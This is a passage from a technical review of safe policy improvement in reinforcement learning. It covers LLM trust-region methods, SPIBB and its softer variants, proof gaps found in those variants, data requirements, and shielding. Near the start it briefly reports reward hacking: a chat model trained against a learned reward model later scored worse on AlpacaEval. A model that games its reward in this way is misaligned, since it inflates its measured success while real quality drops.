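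The theory may still be right that limits should be stricter for early tokens than for late ones, since assigning the same thresholds to random positions gave lower scores than keeping them in order. According to the paper, the training rule uses an estimate that can understate TV, so it does not enforce the theorem's exact condition. For the base models, the budget was also loosened early in training, when large changes were common.

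A method based on different theory also prevented collapse. Melo, Abate and Gal (2025), in *Stabilizing Policy Gradients for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning*, use a simplified model of the network's last layer to predict which tokens would cause an abrupt change in the objective or the policy, and drop them from the update. With a high learning rate and small batches, GRPO collapsed while their method stayed stable, typically dropping fewer than 8 per cent of tokens. It needed up to 30 times fewer samples than GRPO with standard settings. They also prove an improvement guarantee, but in practice they neglect the higher-order terms of their approximation. Several rules for removing extreme updates can therefore stabilise training, so the success of one rule is weak evidence for the inequality used to justify it.

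The experiments also cannot test the improvement bounds. At the thresholds used, the bounds permit any change in reward from total failure to perfect success, so no training curve could contradict them. The curves do show that the methods trained more stably and usually scored higher.

Even a valid improvement guarantee would cover only the reward used in training. Qi and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter chat model against a learned reward model. After 150 steps, the reward was 51.3 with DPPO and 36.7 with GRPO. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares a model's answers with those of a fixed competitor, DPPO won 80.9 per cent of comparisons after adjustment for length, GRPO 77.1 per cent and the original model 59.4 per cent. By step 450, DPPO's reward had risen to 70.3, but later checkpoints did worse on AlpacaEval, a decline that Qi and colleagues attribute to reward hacking.

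## Safe improvement from a fixed dataset by falling back on the baseline

Trust-region methods collect new episodes after every update. Developers can't do this when a trial would be dangerous, or when an action's result takes years to appear, as with some crops and medical treatments. They may then have only a record of what an existing policy did. They want to improve on that policy, called the baseline, without testing the new one before deployment.

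Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), the method of Laroche and colleagues, makes the new policy copy the baseline wherever the dataset has too little data. Elsewhere the new policy can differ from the baseline by any amount, so there is no overall limit on TV or KL. SPIBB guards against error in the estimated environment.

### How small samples mislead

The obvious approach, which Laroche and colleagues call basic RL, is to estimate the environment from the dataset and then find the best policy for that estimate. For each state-action pair, the estimated probability of a next state is the share of recorded visits that led there, and the estimated reward is the average recorded reward.

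A policy optimised on a fixed dataset often fails because the baseline takes some actions very rarely. Suppose that 20 such actions each succeed half the time, and that the dataset contains two trials of each. On average, five of them will succeed in both trials and look perfect, so the optimised policy will favour them. A larger dataset does not reliably fix this, because it may still contain actions that the baseline tried only once or twice in a given state.

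Keeping each update small doesn't solve the problem either. In *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019) consider running trust-region methods or conservative policy iteration (Kakade and Langford's method of mixing policies) on a fixed dataset. If each update only has to stay near the previous policy, training ends up at the same policy as basic RL. If every update has to stay near the baseline, the limit is too strict in states where the data justify a large change.

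### Comparing policies in every plausible environment

In 2016, Petrik, Ghavamzadeh and Chow proposed a more principled approach, called minimising robust baseline regret. They consider every environment statistically compatible with the dataset and choose the policy with the largest worst-case advantage over the baseline across these environments. That worst-case advantage cannot be negative, because the baseline itself is an option and has zero advantage over itself in every environment.

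Comparing the new policy with the baseline within each plausible environment can reveal an improvement that a comparison across environments would miss. Suppose the baseline's return is 0.3 in one environment and 0.5 in another, while the new policy's is 0.35 and 0.55. The new policy is better by 0.05 in both, but a test that compared its worst return, 0.35, with the baseline's best, 0.5, would reject it.

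Petrik and colleagues proved that the exact problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves large cases efficiently. Laroche and colleagues left the proposed approximation out of their experiments, partly because its safety test always failed there. Their criterion is instead to maximise return in the most likely environment, provided that the new policy is worse than the baseline by at most ζ in every plausible environment. SPIBB finds a policy that satisfies this constraint, though not always the best one.

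### One state by hand

SPIBB counts how often each state-action pair occurs in the dataset. If the count is below a threshold N, the new policy must give that action the same probability in that state as the baseline. The remaining probability in that state goes to the action with the highest estimated value among those with counts of at least N. Changing the policy changes the estimated values, so the algorithm recalculates them and repeats the step until the policy stops changing.

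Laroche and colleagues give an example of a state with four actions, two of which were tried too few times in the dataset. Under the relaxed variant of their method, the new policy may give a rarely tried action less probability than the baseline does, but not more.

| Action | Estimated value | Enough visits? | Baseline | SPIBB | Relaxed variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | no | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
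| 2 | 2 | yes | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | yes | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 4 | no | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Basic RL would always choose action 4. SPIBB keeps action 4's probability at 0.2, because its high estimate might be due to luck, and moves action 2's probability of 0.4 to action 3. This raises the estimated value of the state from 2.6 to 3.0. The relaxed variant raises it to 3.2.

The TV between the baseline and the SPIBB policy in this state is 0.4, about 80 times the largest change that the 2015 trust-region theorem could certify at γ = 0.99. The KL with the baseline as its first argument is infinite, because the new policy never takes action 2. If the baseline collected the data, SPIBB still limits the new policy to actions that the baseline sometimes takes, because any other action has a count of zero.

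### The safety theorem

Let |S| and |A| be the numbers of states and actions, and let V_max be the largest absolute value that a discounted return can have. With probability at least 1−δ,

$$J(\text{baseline})-J(\text{learned})\le\frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\ln\frac{2\,|S|\,|A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta}}\;-\;\text{estimated gain}.$$

The estimated gain is the new policy's improvement over the baseline in the estimated environment. It is never negative, because SPIBB can choose the baseline itself. The right-hand side is the tolerance ζ, so the theorem guarantees improvement only if ζ is zero or negative.

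For every state-action pair with at least N visits, the square root limits the sum of absolute errors in the estimated next-state probabilities, which is twice the TV between the true and estimated distributions. The theorem therefore uses the same measure as the bounds on policies, but applies it to environments instead of policies. The factor 2^|S| appears because TV is the largest error over all subsets of the |S| possible next states, so the proof has to rule out a large error for every subset, state and action at once.

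An error in one step's probabilities can affect all the later rewards, which are worth at most V_max. These errors add up over the effective horizon, just as small differences between policies do. If e is the square root in the formula, the estimate of a policy's return is wrong by at most 2eV_max/(1−γ). The theorem compares the new policy with the baseline, and adding the errors in their two estimates gives the factor of 4.

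Laroche and colleagues' proof does not need a separate, accurate estimate for each rarely seen pair. It treats a well-recorded action and any rarely seen actions that follow it as one long action, which ends when the policy next takes a well-recorded action. Both policies behave identically during the rarely seen part. The proof requires that the baseline collected the data, because each recorded visit to the well-recorded action is then also a fair sample of the whole long action.

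The guarantee covers only expected return. It holds with probability 1−δ over the random draw of the dataset, so at 95 per cent confidence, up to one dataset in 20 may produce a policy worse than the baseline by as much as the range of returns permits.

### Thirty-three million visits

Consider an environment with 25 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.95 and a largest return of 1. For 95 per cent confidence, the logarithm is ln(200 × 2²⁵/0.05), or about 25.6. Without crediting any estimated gain, a tolerance of 0.1 requires

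$$N=\frac{32\,V_{\max}^2}{\zeta^2(1-\gamma)^2}\times 25.6=\frac{32}{0.01\times0.0025}\times25.6\approx 33\text{ million}$$

visits to each pair whose probability SPIBB may change freely. The estimated next-state probabilities for those pairs must be within a TV of about 0.0006 of the true ones. If the baseline reaches a state once every 25 steps and takes a certain action there 1 per cent of the time, collecting 33 million visits to that pair takes about 80 billion steps.

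Raising the confidence by lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.001 increases the requirement by only 15 per cent, to about 38 million visits. Counting the new policy's estimated gain lowers the requirement considerably. If the estimated return rises by 0.2, the square-root term can be as large as 0.3, and 3.6 million visits are enough for the same tolerance. With the same gain and 8.2 million visits, the theorem would guarantee that the new policy is no worse than the baseline.

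Laroche and colleagues suspect that one factor of 2 in the proof is unnecessary, and removing it would divide the required number of visits by four. The formula in their main text has the logarithm outside the square root, although the proof puts it inside.

The first experiment with SPIBB used an environment of exactly this size, with thresholds mostly between 5 and 20 visits. The theorem limits the loss to 128 minus the estimated gain at a threshold of 20, and to 256 minus the estimated gain at a threshold of 5. No policy can lose more than 1, so both bounds are vacuous, and the theorem does not guarantee the safety that SPIBB showed in experiments.

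### The horizon and importance sampling

Laroche and colleagues describe the bound as linear in the horizon for a fixed V_max. As with the bounds on per-step differences between policies, this description fits an episode with a single reward at the end. If each step can give a reward of up to 1, V_max equals the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), and the bound grows with the square of that horizon. Ignoring the logarithm, doubling the horizon then requires 16 times as many visits for the same absolute tolerance, compared with four times as many when V_max is fixed. If the tolerance is a fixed share of the largest return, doubling the horizon requires four times as many visits in both cases.

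High-confidence policy improvement, an older family of methods, uses importance sampling to estimate a new policy's return without modeling the environment. It multiplies each recorded return by the episode's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the baseline. The average of these products is an unbiased estimate of the new policy's return. The version that Laroche and colleagues tested trains a policy on part of the data and mixes it with the baseline in different proportions. It then uses the rest of the data to compute a lower confidence limit on each mixture's return, and selects the mixture with the highest limit.

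These tests work even when the number of states is infinite, but they need much more data when episodes are long, because chi-square compounds from step to step. If 1 + chi-square is 1.1 at every step, it is about 13,800 over 100 steps, and estimating even the average ratio to within a standard error of 10 per cent takes about 1.4 million episodes. Over 200 steps, it takes about 19 billion. Laroche and colleagues cite a 2017 result by Guo, Thomas and Brunskill that the data such methods need grows exponentially with the horizon. SPIBB avoids this growth because it estimates the environment one transition at a time and combines the estimates.

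Laroche and colleagues found one way of calculating the lower confidence limits too conservative and another too slow, so they used a t-test, which assumes that the average return is normally distributed. The setting that best balanced return and safety had a nominal confidence of only 10 per cent.

### Gridworld, random environments and a helicopter

In the gridworld experiment, an agent crosses a 5 × 5 grid from one corner to the opposite one and receives a reward of 1 on arrival. It moves in the intended direction 75 per cent of the time. The baseline has an expected return of 0.4, and the best possible policy has 0.6. Laroche and colleagues repeated the experiment 100,000 times, with a new dataset each time. They reported the mean return over all runs and the mean over the worst 1 per cent, which is a conditional value at risk over datasets. This second figure measures the risk of training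 going badly wrong, but not how bad a single episode can be.

Basic RL beat the baseline on average but often produced catastrophic policies, even from fairly large datasets. The relaxed variant of SPIBB had one of the two best mean returns and stayed above the baseline even in the worst 1 per cent of runs. The strict variant did slightly worse, and was slightly unsafe with a low threshold and only ten recorded episodes. A method that subtracts a penalty from the reward of rarely tried actions matched the relaxed variant's mean, but only when its penalty coefficient was close to 0.003. At 0.002 it behaved like basic RL, and at 0.004 it avoided the goal. Even at 0.003, some small datasets led to very poor policies.

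A method that maximised return in the worst plausible environment did worse than basic RL. It learned to stay in the middle of the grid, where data was most plentiful, instead of going to the goal.

The relaxed variant has no safety theorem, because it may cut an action after a few unlucky trials. It still did better than the strict version, probably because a competent baseline tends to avoid bad actions, so the actions it rarely takes are often worth cutting. When Laroche and colleagues collected the data with a random policy instead, the strict version did slightly better. With this data, both versions were unsafe when the threshold was at most 10 and there were at most 20 episodes.

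Laroche and colleagues also generated random environments with 50 states and 4 actions, and baselines of varying quality. With a poor baseline, basic RL was safe and did better on average, while SPIBB was too cautious on small datasets. When the baseline had 90 per cent of the best policy's advantage over random behaviour, the relaxed variant had the best mean, and only the two SPIBB methods avoided serious losses in the worst 1 per cent of runs. Even then, a policy could lose an amount equal to half the gap between the baseline and the best policy. Laroche and colleagues say that the theory predicts such a loss, but at the threshold of 10 visits the theory does not rule out a loss of any size.

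Exact counts are useless for a simulated helicopter with continuous positions and speeds, because the same state almost never occurs twice. Laroche and colleagues replaced them with pseudo-counts, which also include visits to nearby states, and applied the fallback rule to a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the value of each action. They made 300 training runs and reported the mean score and the results for the worst 10 per cent. An ordinary DQN had a lower mean score than the baseline, and its worst runs had the lowest possible score. With the fallback, any threshold of at least 1 improved the mean, and a threshold of at least 8 also improved the worst 10 per cent. The safety theorem does not cover pseudo-counts or neural networks.

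### A softer rule and a flawed proof

SPIBB treats a pair with one visit too few as completely unknown. Nadjahi and colleagues replaced the threshold with a budget. In every state, the new policy π must satisfy

$$\sum_a e(s,a)\,\big|\pi(a\mid s)-\pi_b(a\mid s)\big|\le\epsilon,$$

where π_b is the baseline and e(s,a) is an error limit that shrinks with the square root of the number of visits. The sum is twice the TV between the two policies in that state, except that a change to a poorly recorded action counts for more. Suppose e is 0.2 for two familiar actions and 2 for a rare one. With a budget of 0.4, the policy can move all its probability from one familiar action to the other, but it can move only 0.18 from a familiar action to the rare one.

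In random environments with a strong baseline, this method, called Soft-SPIBB, beat both versions of SPIBB on average and in the worst 1 per cent of runs. On the helicopter task, at the best setting, its worst 10 per cent of runs averaged higher than the baseline's mean.

Nadjahi and colleagues described Soft-SPIBB as provably safe, but their proof assumed that the expected error limit for the next state-action pair is at most κ times the limit for the current pair, for some constant κ below 1/γ. *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues, 2022) showed that this assumption can fail for any discount factor γ.

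Scholl and colleagues' counterexample is a state with one action that leads to n final states with equal probability. Each final state therefore gets on average 1/n of the first state's visits. Error limits shrink with the square root of the number of visits, so they are on average at least √n times as large in the final states. The assumption fails once √n exceeds 1/γ, so two final states are enough for any γ above 0.707. Scholl and colleagues also searched the random environments from the original experiments and found no case with γ above 0.6 in which the assumption held everywhere.

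Nadjahi and colleagues had a second theorem that did not need this assumption. It required the new policy's actions in every state to have an average estimated value at least as high as the baseline's. Their algorithms met this requirement only if they stopped after one round of improvement. Scholl and colleagues found a gap in this theorem's proof too. It applied a statistical inequality for averages of independent samples to values calculated from the estimated environment, which are not such averages. They replaced those values with averages of recorded returns and added the requirement on estimated values to every round. For the corrected algorithm, the loss is at most εG_max/(1−γ) with probability 1−δ, where G_max is the largest absolute return. This bound requires the recorded returns for each state-action pair to be independent, so they can't come from overlapping stretches of one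 long recording.

Here the guaranteed limit does not depend on the size of the dataset, but more data lowers the error limits, which lets the policy change more within the same budget.

Scholl and colleagues tested how useful this is in a game where a boat earns more the closer it gets to a waterfall without going over. The game has 25 states and 5 actions, and returns range from 0 to 80. They allowed a loss of 8 from a baseline with a return of 29.5, which guarantees a return of at least 21.5. With the same tolerance, SPIBB would need about 2.07 million visits per state-action pair at 95 per cent confidence. Their printed figure of 1.83 million corresponds to 5 per cent confidence. They left SPIBB out of the test because it would need so many visits.

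The table shows the average return over the worst 1 per cent of 10,000 runs. The middle column uses a sharper error limit that accounts for the variance of the recorded returns. The last two columns are for DUIPI, a method that lowers the value of uncertain actions instead of restricting the policy.

| Recorded steps | Corrected soft method | With variance-based limit | DUIPI | DUIPI's own lower bound |
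|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 29.6 | 29.6 | 29.7 | 25.2 |
| 100,000 | 30.4 | 30.9 | 30.1 | 29.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 32.1 | 35.4 | 38.0 | 37.6 |

With 5,000 steps, the methods mostly reproduce the baseline. With a million steps, DUIPI comes within about 5 units of the best possible return, 43.1, and its bound is nearly exact. But that bound assumes normally distributed values and ignores correlations between errors, so it is weaker evidence than a theorem. All the bounds were set to hold in 99 per cent of runs but held in every run, which suggests they are looser than necessary.

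When Scholl and colleagues tuned each method for performance, the best SPIBB-type method was another without a proof. It uses the soft budget but, like the relaxed variant, counts only increases in an action's probability against the budget. The tuned soft methods had δ = 1, which corresponds to zero confidence. Methods that penalise uncertain actions tended to have higher mean performance, while those that restrict the policy did better in the worst runs, especially with little data.

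### Fewer visits for the same guarantee

*More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) removes the factor 2^|S| from the theorem. It treats an action with many possible next states as a series of yes-or-no questions, first whether the action led to state 1, then, if not, whether it led to state 2, and so on. The policy's return is the same in the rewritten environment. The rewriting adds at most about |S|²|A| artificial states, but their number enters the formula only through a logarithm. The rewriting is only in the proof, so SPIBB itself runs as before.

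They also derived a second bound by calculating the uncertainty in each yes-or-no probability directly, starting from the assumption that all its values are equally likely. The table shows the three bounds for the earlier example and for a version with 1,000 states.

| Bound | Visits per pair, 25 states | Visits per pair, 1,000 states |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 33 million | 900 million |
| Two outcomes per step | 18 million | 28 million |
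| Two outcomes, direct calculation | 13 million | 22 million |

Wienhöft and colleagues say that these numbers are still infeasible in practice. In their experiments, they chose a small threshold for the original bound, calculated its tolerance, and used the new bounds to find lower thresholds with the same tolerance. In the gridworld, the policy learned with the lowest threshold began to improve on the baseline with about half as much data as with the original threshold. This shows that the original threshold was higher than necessary, but at such small thresholds the shared tolerance does not rule out serious losses.

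Knowing the environment's structure can save far more data. If a floor is equally slippery everywhere, a slip in one place is evidence about every other place. Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025), in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, add up the visits to all state-action pairs known to share the same transition probabilities. Without using any data, they also discard any action whose best possible result is worse than what another action guarantees. In several environments, one or both techniques reduced the data needed by about a factor of 100.

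With pooling, one wrong estimate affects many pairs at once. In three of the environments, some of the worst runs fell below the baseline, and by more than with ordinary SPIBB. Engelen and colleagues note that every loss was within the permitted tolerance. In one of the three, a taxi-driving task, that tolerance was about 2,895 units, much larger than any observed loss, so staying within it is weak support for the guarantee. In another, raising the threshold from 200 to 1,000 visits reduced the losses.

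The fallback rule also needs the baseline's action probabilities, which the operators of an old system may not have. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) covers the case where these probabilities must be estimated from the same dataset. The estimate is least reliable in rarely visited states, where the new policy relies on it most.

Other researchers have extended the idea beyond a single agent learning from a fixed dataset. In *Deep SPI*, Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025) prove related results for agents that continue to collect data and learn a model of their environment. Their algorithm keeps each new policy close to the current one, and it matched or beat strong methods, including PPO, on a standard set of 57 Atari games. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) uses the fallback rule to compute new strategies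 for multiplayer games from shared data. Each new strategy is no worse than the player's existing mix of strategies, up to estimation error, though it may not be the best reply to the opponents.

### When the baseline is unsafe

If the baseline causes accidents, a policy that copies it will cause them too. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) therefore combines SPIBB with a shield, which forbids actions that are too likely to lead to an unsafe state. The method uses the dataset to calculate a range for each transition probability. For each action, it then finds the chance of reaching a target without entering an unsafe state, assuming the worst probabilities in those ranges and the safest possible behaviour afterwards. If this chance is too low, the shield removes the action from both the new policy and the baseline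 that it falls back on.

The experiments compared the methods with and without the shield in four environments, with 1,000 runs each and SPIBB thresholds of 3 to 7 visits. When data were scarce, the shield generally improved both the mean result and the worst 1 per cent of runs. In the largest environment, a version of Pac-Man with about 118,000 states, even the worst 1 per cent of shielded runs did better than the average unshielded run at every dataset size.

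The comparison is somewhat uneven because the shield also requires knowing which states are unsafe and which transitions are possible. With 50 states, 4 actions and 4 possible outcomes per action, three visits to a state-action pair leave its probability ranges so wide that they rule out almost nothing. Narrowing them to within 0.1 of the estimate takes about 480 visits, so much of the shield's advantage on small datasets probably comes from the extra knowledge.

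The shield's guarantee also applies to only one decision at a time. Galesloot and colleagues say that the shield ignores past risk. In three of their environments, it allows an action if the chance of a later violation is below 20 per cent, assuming the agent behaves as safely as possible from then on. Suppose an action has a 10 per cent chance of causing an accident and otherwise returns the agent to the same state, where a perfectly safe action is also available. The shield allows the risky action every time, and a policy that takes it ten times in a row has a 65 per cent chance of causing an accident.
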